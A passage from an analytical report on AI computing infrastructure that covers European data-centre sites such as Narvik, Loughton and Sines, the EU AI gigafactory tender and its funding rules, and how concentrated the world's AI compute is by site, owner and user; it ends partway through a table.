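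### Norway

Norway has cheap hydropower, and more computing is due there soon than anywhere else in Europe. According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*, CoreWeave's site at Øvrebø, in southern Norway, has had 51,000 H100e of computing capacity since July 2025. CoreWeave rents the building from the Norwegian firm Bulk. In August 2026 Epoch AI saw a large clearing beside the building but couldn't tell whether CoreWeave would use the land.

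Nscale has two main sites of its own inside the Arctic Circle, at Glomfjord and Narvik. According to Nscale, Glomfjord has 30 megawatts in operation and room for 60. Narvik has a design capacity of 230 megawatts, with plans for another 290. OpenAI originally chose Narvik for its first European project, Stargate Norway. *Stargate Norway* (Crouse, 2025) describes the project as a data centre for about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI pulled back in the spring of 2026, and Microsoft is now the likely user. The Abilene expansion also continued after losing its first customer.

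Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that two buildings with 92 megawatts will be running by 31 December 2026. In satellite images from 5 July, the first building's cooling looked complete, but workers were still installing cooling at the second, and neither building was running. The press has since reported that the site is behind schedule.

The computing estimate for Narvik also looks high. Epoch AI projects 265,000 H100e from 92 megawatts, or about 350 watts per H100e. Colossus 2, which uses Blackwell chips, needs about 850 watts per H100e, and Epoch AI's projection for the Rubin chips at Sines implies about 455. Narvik's power would supply about 200,000 H100e at the Sines rate and about 108,000 at the Colossus 2 rate. Any of these figures would make Narvik the largest site in Europe for the time being.

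### Loughton

Nscale's British project shows that an announced site can fail even with a customer, chips and government support. Converge Digest's *Nscale confirms UK expansion with Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI* describes a plan for 23,040 GB300 chips in Loughton, north-east of London, with 50 megawatts of power from early 2027, expandable to 90 megawatts. The chips would provide about 58,000 H100e, more than any operating site in the table.

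Nscale's data center site in Loughton, Essex, was still a scaffolding yard in March 2026. Microsoft, the only customer, withdrew in October. ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* reports that the local grid company had told Nscale it couldn't supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

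A related project, Stargate UK, was to start in early 2026 with up to 8,000 GPUs for OpenAI and might have grown to 31,000. OpenAI paused it in April 2026.

### How far behind the United States

At the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 46 times as much computing capacity as Sines, according to Epoch AI's latest estimates. The ratio had been about 35 in June, and it rose even though Sines lost no chips. Colossus 2 had 38 times as much IT power. If Mistral's site does have 45,000 H100e, the largest American site has 33 times its capacity.

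The gap looks less discouraging when measured in time. Epoch AI expects Sines to reach 472,000 H100e in September 2027, and New Carlisle had 471,000 in December 2025, a lag of 21 months. On Start Campus's timetable, the lag is at least 24 months. If Sines runs four to eight months behind Epoch AI's date, as is typical of the American sites that ran late, the lag will be 25 to 29 months.

Growth links the two measures:

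size ratio = (growth per year)^(lag in years)

If the largest American site grows 3.3 times a year, a site that stays 21 months behind will always be about one-eighth as large. Sines could do somewhat better in late 2027, because few American sites are due to set records before the last months of that year. Colossus 2 should have about 1.8 million H100e by then, nearly four times as much as Sines. The ratio would soon worsen again, because Fairwater Wisconsin will be almost ten times as large as a two-building Sines when it reaches its planned 4.5 million H100e in 2028.

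The 21-month lag is also a projection that depends on one building, SIN02, opening. The lag is longer if measured by the capacity running now. The largest American clusters passed 32,000 H100e sometime between late 2023 and August 2024, so Sines was 27 to 35 months behind in November 2026. This lag grows by a month every month until SIN02 opens.

### Why the gap exists

Electricity prices are the most familiar explanation. Social Market Foundation's *How to power AI* (2025) puts British electricity prices at four times the American level. *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European policy think tank interface, reports that OpenAI cited high electricity costs and regulatory uncertainty when it paused its British project, and that Mistral chose Sweden for a €1.2 billion investment partly because power there is relatively cheap.

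But chips cost so much that a moderate difference in power prices adds little to the total cost of a site. With an overhead factor of 1.2 and average use of 70 percent, a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power consumes about 7.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Epoch AI reports electricity costs of 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour at Narvik and up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. An extra 5 cents would add about $1.8 billion over five years, or 5 percent of the $38 billion needed to build and equip the site. A fourfold difference matters much more. If an American site paid 7 cents and a British one 28, the British site would spend about $7.7 billion more over five years, a fifth of the cost of the site. Power prices can explain why companies prefer Norway to England, but not why Norway has no gigawatt site.

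Access to the grid is a more serious obstacle, and Loughton is the clearest case. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages* reports that 315 British data-centre projects with a combined demand of 73 gigawatts are waiting for connections, while the country's peak demand is about 45 gigawatts. The length of the queue proves little by itself, because many of the applications are speculative, as they are in Texas, where the queue is more than five times the state's record demand. Ofgem, the energy regulator, wants to charge developers between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection, or £21 million to £64 million for a 90-megawatt site.

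Loughton differs from the large American sites in having to wait for a fairly small amount of power. SpaceXAI got round a similar problem in Memphis by running gas turbines across the state border. British developers are beginning to consider gas too. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* reports plans for around 100 data centres to have their own gas-fired power stations.

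The evidence that permitting obstructs projects is weaker. Computer Weekly reports that most of the data-centre capacity planned in Scotland has no planning consent, but two projects make up more than 99 percent of that capacity. Both are still in public consultation and haven't finished their applications, so their lack of consent isn't evidence of obstruction. At Sines, construction began about a year after the government gave the project special status.

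Companies like Nscale find it harder to raise capital than the American giants do. TechRadar reports that Nscale has raised about $3.4 billion ahead of its planned stock-market listing. Epoch AI estimates that the second building at Sines alone adds $7.5 billion to the site's cost, and Nscale has several other sites to equip. Wilson says that SIN02 needs unusually large financing and that Microsoft will have to back it. However, big investors also put their own money into Europe. Hong (2026), in *Meet the data center capital of Europe*, reports that Google has joined Microsoft and TikTok in committing over $30.2 billion to Finland.

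That dependence on Microsoft points to what is probably the most important explanation, the lack of large European AI customers. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) describes a single contract that covers four data centres and is worth up to $24 billion. Microsoft is the user at Sines, the likely user at Narvik and the former customer at Loughton. Among European developers, only Mistral has a site of comparable size, and it is small by American standards. Pilz and colleagues likewise attribute the American lead to the dominance of American companies in cloud computing and AI development. The companies that need a million H100e in one place are nearly all American, and they have mostly built such sites in the United States.

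A large site needs a customer and grid power at the same time. Loughton had a customer but couldn't get the power it needed, while SIN01 had power but went without AI chips for more than a year.

### Whether the listings miss European sites

Of the dozens of sites in Epoch AI's record series of June 2026, only Sines was in Europe. The series left out Mäntsälä, Bruyères-le-Châtel and CoreWeave's Norwegian site, which was larger than Sines and had been running for almost a year. Epoch AI began with American sites, so the gap between American and European sites could partly reflect where its researchers looked.

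*Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario project on European AI policy, uses a database of publicly known AI data centres in Europe, including Norway and the United Kingdom. It projects that they will have 2.3 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Sines, Øvrebø and Narvik would have a combined 167 megawatts, about one-fourteenth of that total, even if Narvik opened on time. The forecast assumes that companies will complete most of their announced projects, so 2.3 gigawatts may be too high, but smaller European sites clearly add up to far more than a list of the largest ones would suggest.

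The objection is much stronger for Europe's total than for its largest site. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry* argues that Europe's deficit is even larger at individual data centres than in overall computing. Europe 2031's figures are consistent with that, since its 2.3 gigawatts for the whole continent is less than the power of two sites the size of Colossus 2. Counting Mäntsälä instead of Sines as the EU's largest operating site would shrink the gap from a factor of 46 to about 30. The gap would close only if the listings had missed a site with more than a gigawatt of power, which seems unlikely in countries where even a 90-megawatt connection is reported in the national news.

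## Europe's announced sites and the EU gigafactory programme

The European Union wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing facilities that private groups would build and own, with public bodies as early customers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which also buys Europe's public supercomputers, opened the competition on 30 July 2026 and had not chosen any winners by early December. At the smallest sizes the tender allows, all seven together would have about 330,000 to 550,000 H100e, less than the 818,000 already at New Carlisle.

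### From AI Factories to gigafactories

The European Commission announced the gigafactory programme in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. The Commission intended €20 billion of that for gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips.

The smaller AI Factories at public supercomputing centres came before the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the total investment in the 19 AI Factories at €2.6 billion. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts the cost of a single gigafactory at €4 billion to €5 billion or more. Seven gigafactories would cost roughly €30 billion, so the programme relies on private money.

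An informal call for expressions of interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. These committed nobody to anything. The formal tender is much more demanding, and it has two parts, called lots:

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Possible host countries | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
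| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 units | 40,000 units |
| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 units | 100,000 units |
| Minimum power, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Firm EU money per project | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Possible further EU money per project | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The units are H100-equivalents on EuroHPC JU's own index, which differs from the H100e used for other sites.

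Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* names the ten possible host countries and eight more that would contribute money to Lot 1. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven member states (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so the ten possible hosts are in effect competing for as few as seven places.

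### How the public money works

A consortium raises the money, builds the gigafactory and runs it. Before construction, the EU and the participating states sign a contract to buy computing time at an agreed price. They start paying only after the facility has passed a technical audit and begun operating, and payments continue for five years.

The EU's share can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. Member states must at least match it, so together they pay for computing time worth roughly a third of that cost. The consortium must pay the rest, plus the full cost of the buildings and of running the site.

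The headline €10 billion in public money is the most the programme could spend, with half coming from the EU and half from member states. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available in the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have yet to agree on. With matching national money, the firm public commitment is therefore about €2 billion, compared with the advertised €30 billion.

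The 17 percent limit could lower the total further. To get the full €1 billion from the EU, a large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment. A €5 billion project could get at most €850 million, even if it spent all of that €5 billion on equipment.

Public buyers will get a managed service without reserved chips. In the first contract for a medium gigafactory, half the computing time goes to platforms on which researchers and developers can build models, and half to ready-made services such as hosted models. For a large gigafactory, the split is 60 to 40. If a public user needs the chips together for a very large training run, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide them.

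EuroHPC JU won't select a bid, however high it scores, unless the host country has firmly committed its share of the first-phase funding. Romania, where a consortium has proposed a gigafactory near the Black Sea, was not among the eighteen states that had signed up at the launch.

### The moving dates

EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave "February 2026 or later" as the planned date for the call for gigafactory bids. The call opened about six months after that February, with bids due on 12 November.

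A week before that deadline, EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budgets and submit their financial commitments. The deadline for Lot 2 "remains" 3 December, which implies that EuroHPC JU had already extended it by three weeks. The lots cover different groups of countries, so a French or Finnish bid has until February, while a German or Spanish one was due in December.

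Under the rules presented in June, national commitments become binding six weeks before bids close. If that deadline still applies, the Lot 1 governments have until 24 December 2026 to confirm their funding. France has pledged €100 million, exactly enough to match the EU's first-phase contribution to one medium project.

When it launched the call, EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027. The updated call page gives no award date. If "early 2027" meant the end of March, EuroHPC JU allowed up to four and a half months to evaluate the bids. The table applies the same interval to the new deadlines and assumes the consortia sign contracts straight away.

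| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
| Award and contract | late June 2027 | late April 2027 |
| Latest start of first phase | late December 2028 | late October 2028 |
| Full minimum size | late 2029 | late 2029 |

Awards in early 2027 look unlikely for Lot 1, because its bids arrive in February and experts must then assess the technology and finances in each application, which can run to 300 pages. Awards by then are still possible for Lot 2, which is ranked separately.

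The Commission wants the first gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Opens Bids for Seven AI Super-Hubs*. Consortia have at most 18 months between contract and operation, so a fast one could meet this target. If it signed its contract in late April 2027, it would have about 14 months.

That would be quick for a site on bare land, since the first buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene took about 16 months to open. But the first phase needs only about 15 to 50 megawatts, less than half the IT power of one building at Abilene. A consortium with an existing building and a grid connection has a reasonable chance of meeting the date.

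The second phase is less certain. Consortia will have up to 12 months to expand once new EU money is available, which can't happen before 2028. The late-2029 date assumes the money is ready when the first phase opens. If governments agree the budget late, the gigafactories will stay at their first-phase size for longer, unless the consortia pay for the expansion themselves.

### What 100,000 chips means

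The Commission originally promised 100,000 of the latest chips, but the tender's minimum is 100,000 H100-equivalents, which as few as 14,000 chips could provide. JUPITER, the public machine that EuroHPC JU uses as its benchmark, has about 24,000 chips, though they are much slower.

EuroHPC JU's index also gives more credit to new chips than a comparison of 8-bit speeds does. It averages performance over several number formats and makes an allowance for memory bandwidth. Formats with 4 bits count for 22.5 percent of the score, and the H100 scores zero there because it doesn't support them. An Nvidia GB300 counts as 4.55 units on this index but supplies only about 2.5 H100e. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin the figures are 7.26 units and about 6.7 H100e, at the rate Epoch AI expects for Sines. The conversion is:

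H100e = units × (H100e per chip ÷ index score per chip)

For 100,000 units made up of GB300s, that gives 100,000 × 2.5 ÷ 4.55, or about 55,000 H100e.

| What is counted | With GB300s | With Vera Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| One large gigafactory at the minimum | 55,000 H100e | 92,000 H100e |
| All seven at the first-phase minimum | 120,000 H100e | 200,000 H100e |
| All seven at the second-phase minimum | 330,000 H100e | 550,000 H100e |
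| All seven, using all of their minimum power | 1.1 million H100e | 2.0 million H100e |
| One with 100,000 actual chips | 250,000 H100e | 670,000 H100e |
| Seven with 100,000 actual chips each | 1.8 million H100e | 4.7 million H100e |

The Vera Rubin column is more realistic for sites opening in late 2028, because the tender rewards new chips. On that basis, the seven gigafactories together would open with about as much computing capacity as Colossus 1 had in February 2025. At the second-phase minimum, their combined capacity would be slightly more than the 472,000 H100e that Epoch AI projects for Sines after its second building opens.

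The power requirement gives a higher estimate. The seven must have at least 930 megawatts in total by the second phase, although bidders can argue for less. The minimum number of chips would use only a fraction of that, so a consortium that found enough customers could install several times as many. The fourth row of the table converts the 930 megawatts to H100e, using the power per H100e of Colossus 2 and of the planned building at Sines. EuroHPC JU's definition of this power seems to include some cooling equipment, so these results may be somewhat high.

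The tender gives bidders little reason to go far beyond the minimum size. A large gigafactory that doubles its final size from 100,000 to 200,000 units gains at most 5 points out of 100 in the final ranking. Units above 200,000 earn no further points, and EU funding doesn't rise with size beyond the fixed limits.

Europe's planned sites are much smaller than the largest American sites due in 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin should have 4.5 million H100e and 2,263 megawatts of IT power when finished. Together, all seven gigafactories would have 12 percent of Fairwater's computing capacity at the minimum, or about 45 percent if they filled their power with Vera Rubins. Even under the original promise, seven sites with 100,000 Vera Rubins each would together only roughly match Fairwater. At Epoch AI's standard rate, Fairwater would cost about $86 billion, nearly three times the nominal figure for the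 whole European programme.

A gigafactory bid may also cover several sites, as long as one of them reaches 75,000 units in the second phase. The largest site in such a project might therefore have only 41,000 to 69,000 H100e, not much more than the largest European sites have now.

### The known bids

EuroHPC JU keeps bids confidential, so most public information comes from the consortia's announcements. The consortia could have changed their plans before the deadline, and an announcement doesn't prove that a group submitted a bid.

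The Nordic and Baltic plan is one of the most recent. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda would link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia. They had not yet chosen a location for a fourth site, in Sweden. Finland backs Lot 1, so the group probably has until February to bid. Spreading the project across several sites is a disadvantage, because sites below gigafactory size don't count towards the score for scale. Nscale, a British company, can take part but cannot lead, because the lead company and its controlling owners must be based in the EU.

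In Spain, Telefónica leads a joint bid with Portuguese partners for a site at Móra la Nova, in Catalonia. The site would start with 54 megawatts and could grow to 179, which meets the minimum for a large gigafactory but is less than the 233 megawatts of IT power due at Sines in 2027.

The French cloud company Scaleway leads the AION consortium, which aims for 200 megawatts and the equivalent of 288,000 H100s across several clusters. France is in Lot 1, where the score for scale stops rising at 100,000 units, so AION would have to justify most of its planned capacity on commercial grounds.

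Germany has more than one contender. Deutsche Telekom and the Canadian investor Brookfield have discussed a partnership, and the retail group Schwarz may join. A separate Bavarian group, Blue Swan, wants to build near Schweinfurt. If the German government funds only the best German bid, the others can't win however well they score.

Under the preliminary rules from June, a consortium bidding for a gigafactory must have built and operated at least one AI facility with 5 megawatts of IT load in the past three years. A large gigafactory needs thirty times that load. The low requirement lets European firms compete, but a winner may never have built anything on that scale.

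### Private campuses

The largest private plans in the EU are in France, and they are bigger than anything in the gigafactory programme. In February 2025, the cloud company Fluidstack signed a memorandum with the French government for a one-gigawatt AI campus and aimed to open the first part in 2026. At the end of November 2026, the largest AI site known to be running in France was still Mistral's, with up to 44 megawatts. The first part of Fluidstack's campus was therefore either late or much smaller than the plan suggested.

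A second project has stronger backers: the Emirati investment company MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. In May 2025, they announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus in the Paris region, and they later named a site near Fouju, south-east of the city. They planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to begin operating in 2028. If they finish it, the campus will have more power than the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories. All 1.4 gigawatts count only as announced until someone confirms building work.

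The private plans in the Nordic countries are smaller but benefit from cheap power. Nebius plans a 310-megawatt site in Finland, more than twice the minimum for a medium gigafactory, and Mistral is investing €1.2 billion in Sweden. Nscale may add 290 megawatts at Narvik, in Norway, which is outside the EU.

Private developers can choose their own customers and don't have to wait for a public tender, but they have no guaranteed public buyer and risk paying interest on an idle building. The first building at Sines stood without AI chips for about 17 months. The gigafactory programme would reduce that risk on roughly a third of the equipment cost, but a consortium would still have to find commercial customers for most of its capacity.

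### The dispute over the programme

Supporters argue that Europe should not depend on foreign companies for AI computing on this scale. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called access to it "a strategic necessity", IBTimes UK reports. Researchers, hospitals and small firms would also get capacity they could not afford to build.

The argument from access is fairly strong, even at the minimum size. A public project using a third of a large gigafactory at 40 percent of peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 7 to 11 weeks. The resulting model would be substantial by the standards of recent years, though the largest American developers will probably train much bigger ones by 2029. The argument's practical weakness is that the contracts don't guarantee any public user such a large share for that long.

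IBTimes UK also reports that the programme would more than double Europe's AI computing capacity, which may be true of public capacity but is doubtful for the total. The Europe 2031 project forecasts that Europe, including Norway and the United Kingdom, will have 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The gigafactories' minimum of 0.93 gigawatts would add about 40 percent to that.

Critics, including Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, point out that almost everything inside the buildings will be American. The tender supports this objection, as every chip on EuroHPC JU's index list comes from Nvidia, AMD or Google. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The tender only encourages consortia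 to consider European chips by the second phase. It expects a European software system within four years of opening.

The programme can still give Europe some independence, even without European chips. The tender requires EU staff to run critical services within the EU and to keep operational data there, under European law. If the United States restricted new sales, chips already installed would keep working, but a site could not easily replace them or add more.

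Foreign cloud companies pose a harder problem for supporters. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that hyperscalers may become anchor customers, large early tenants that make a project financially viable. They can run their own services on their part of the facility, which may be exempt from the sovereignty rules. A European firm that rented computing through such a tenant could lose much of the legal protection the programme promises.

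As a safeguard, user screening covers the whole facility, including any part that a foreign company manages. Bidders must also explain how they will bring in more European customers over time. But Open Future, which works on digital policy, expects the companies with enough demand to be largely those that already dominate Europe's cloud market. Microsoft filled the first building at Sines, which supports this view.

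Some of the intended beneficiaries also have concerns. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, asked for a selection process that delivers "a truly European AI infrastructure". The tender partly meets this request by requiring an EU-controlled company with real decision-making power to lead each project, but other members may come from dozens of eligible countries, including the United States.

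Open Future's deeper criticism is that nobody knows whether Europe will need computing in this form. By paying for very large facilities in advance, the EU encourages European developers to build the kind of AI that needs them. The first contracts strengthen this point, because between 40 and 50 percent of the time public buyers will get is for ready-made services. Smaller data centres could also provide these, since answering users' requests doesn't require a huge cluster. The case for concentrating the chips in one place therefore rests mainly on training large models, which few European organisations besides Mistral do at scale.

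The public purchases guarantee some demand, and the staged design limits the damage if the rest of the demand doesn't appear, because EuroHPC JU could see how much the first phase is used before signing contracts for the second. But staging also makes it harder to catch up with the United States, since the gigafactories would be waiting for their next round of funding while the American sites planned for 2028 were already opening.

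## What the growth says about the concentration of compute

Many people see the gigawatt sites as a sign that AI computing is ending up in fewer hands. IFP, an American think tank, puts the US share of the world's AI computing at roughly 75 percent and argues that the growth of the largest clusters suggests the US will stay dominant. A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

1. The largest sites are growing faster than the rest of the world's AI computing.
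2. A few companies own them.
3. The owners control what the chips are used for.
4. The sites are in one country.

If all four premises are true, a small group of American companies is gaining control of the world's AI computing. But the premises are about different kinds of concentration, and one kind can rise while another stays flat.

| Concentration by | What it measures | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
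| Site | Share of the world's computing in one place | About 3 percent at the largest site, November 2026 |
| Owner | Share held by the companies that own the chips | 71 percent at five US hyperscalers, end of 2025 |
| User | Share that runs one developer's models | 10 to 15 percent at OpenAI, end of 2025 |
| Country | Share inside one country's borders | 72 percent in the United States, total since 2022 |

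### Whether the largest sites outgrow the rest

A site's share of the world's computing rises only if the site grows faster than the world total:

growth in share = growth of the largest site ÷ growth of world capacity

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The capacity of the largest site at any given time has grown at the same rate since August 2024. On these figures, the largest site's share of the world's capacity hasn't changed over that period.

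The two rates cover different periods, though. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the capacity added worldwide each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds that these additions have grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the growth of total capacity gradually settles at that rate. This seems to be happening, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives growth of 2.6 times for world capacity in the latest year.

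If the record site's compute grows 3.3 times a year and the total grows 2.6 times, the site's share rises by about 27 percent a year. But the simulated range for the site's growth is 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, so the growth rates alone can't show whether its share is rising. The yearly change could be anywhere from a 12 percent fall to a near doubling.

New Carlisle's 690,000 H100e in March 2026 was about 3.4 percent of the 20.2 million H100e that manufacturers had sold through 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. We can use that figure to calculate the share a year earlier.

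| Largest site | H100e | World stock used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, December 2024 | 100,000 | 6.7 million (end of 2024) | 1.5% |
| Colossus 1, March 2025 | 200,000 | 6.7 million (end of 2024) | 3.0% |
| New Carlisle, December 2025 | 471,000 | 20.2 million (end of 2025) | 2.3% |
| New Carlisle, March 2026 | 690,000 | 20.2 million (end of 2025) | 3.4% |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | 1,112,000 | about 42 million (September 2026) | 2.7% |

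The last stock figure is an estimate. It is the roughly 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 multiplied by 2.6, the latest year's growth factor, assuming that year ended in September 2026.

The share rose from 1.5 to 2.3 percent from December to December, but only from 3.0 to 3.4 percent from March to March. Both March figures are somewhat too high because they leave out three months of chip sales. The increase depends so much on the month because Colossus 1 doubled in February 2025. By the end of November 2026, with 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2 and a world stock that had presumably kept growing, the share was about 3 percent.

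The stock of chips sold is also larger than the stock in use. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and New Carlisle had 2.9 percent of them. If the delay is six months, the total is about 12 million and New Carlisle's share is 3.9 percent. On any of these figures, the largest site in the world had a few percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

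In early November 2026, the five largest sites by IT power had a combined 3.9 gigawatts, about 26 percent of the 15.1 gigawatts in Epoch AI's listing. The listing covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a wide margin of error. If it covers the same share of power, the five sites had about 12 percent of the world total, or between 8 and 20 percent given that margin.

The top five had 4.4 million H100e of computing capacity in early November, about a tenth of the estimated world stock. The same calculation with the June 2026 series gives 8 percent for the end of 2025 and 5 percent for the end of 2024. Both increases are uncertain. The 2024 share is probably too low because the listing contains few sites that opened before 2025, and the increase during 2026 is small compared with the errors in the site estimates.

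Much new computing capacity goes outside the largest sites. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the total capacity of Colossus 2. Sites that would once have set size records have also become common. In Epoch AI's June series, only Colossus 1 had reached 100,000 H100e by the end of 2024, but more than 20 sites had by the start of June 2026. Epoch AI has since revised some of these estimates.

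The largest site's share of the world's computing could still rise. If the site kept growing 3.3-fold a year and the world stock 2.6-fold, its share would be about 8 percent by the end of 2030, but that would take far more electricity than is planned for any known project. On the slower power trend, the site would have 8 to 10 gigawatts of facility power by then. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2031, so the site's share would be 2 to 3 percent, about the same as New Carlisle's at the start of 2026.

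The largest sites have grown at least about as fast as the world total, and probably a little faster since 2024. The difference in growth rates is small, so the premise that the largest sites are outgrowing the rest is weak.

### Who owns the chips

The evidence for concentration by owner is much stronger. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100e. Meta had 2.3 million, about 11 percent, which leaves around 35 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together.

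These estimates aren't fully independent of the site listing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists its sources as analysts' estimates, company disclosures, capital spending and Epoch AI's own analysis of the largest data centres. To estimate the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the hyperscalers and adjusts the result using their capital spending. Google's large share comes mainly from its own TPUs, which Nvidia's figures don't include.

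The total is firmer than the split between companies, which relies on analysts. The rise from 63 to 71 percent is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* has data on Amazon's and Huawei's chips only from 2024, so the starting share is based on incomplete records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also puts a significant minority of the world's chips in an "Other" category, which may include unidentified large owners.

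Over a longer period, private companies have gained share from governments and universities. Epoch AI puts the private share of AI computing at 40 percent in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. Private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and public capacity by a factor of 1.8. These figures come from the older clusters dataset, which misses much of what Google and Amazon own, so the true private share in 2025 was probably above 80 percent.

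The companies that own the largest sites aren't necessarily those with the most computing overall. At the end of November 2026, the five sites with the most computing had five different owners, and Google wasn't one of them. Google has the most AI chips of any company in the world, but has spread them over many medium-sized campuses. SpaceXAI, which owns the largest site, had about 550,000 H100e at its two Memphis sites at the end of 2025, less than 3 percent of the world stock.

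Only a few companies own the chips, and that would be true even if each had built fifty small data centres instead of a few very large ones. A ranking of sites is therefore a poor guide to which companies have the most computing power.

### Who uses them

The companies best known for frontier AI use less of the world's computing power than readers might expect. The estimates below are for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calls them more tentative than its usual data.

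| Developer | Estimated H100e in use | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 600,000 to 700,000 | xAI |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million in operation | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of Meta's | Meta |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the computing then in operation, depending on how long chips take to install. The laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent. All five together probably used less than half.

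OpenAI's figure has the best evidence. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion to H100e assumes each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with an allowance for installation time. The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

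The rest of the computing has many uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies using its Gemini models. Meta needs many chips to choose what appears in people's feeds. Smaller developers, image and video generators, and companies running freely available models use much of what remains.

However, the frontier developers' share of compute may grow quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Measured against all chips sold, OpenAI's share rose from about 6 percent to 8 percent in a year. Anthropic was probably growing even faster. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which let it sign large new contracts with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave.

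Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. If the world total grew only 2.6 times a year, as it did most recently, their share would double in about 19 months.

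The growth in this illustration can't continue for long, because the two companies can't use more than the whole supply. As they approached that limit, their growth would have to slow to the rate at which the industry adds chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

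There are also reasons to expect a slower rise. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts at the end of 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from 3 before. Demand for freely available models, which many companies can host, may also be surging. Even so, the frontier developers have been gaining share, and by mid-2026 they already had contracts for much more capacity.

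### Whether the owner controls the use

At the largest sites, the owner and the user are usually different companies.

| Site, 30 November 2026 | H100e | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
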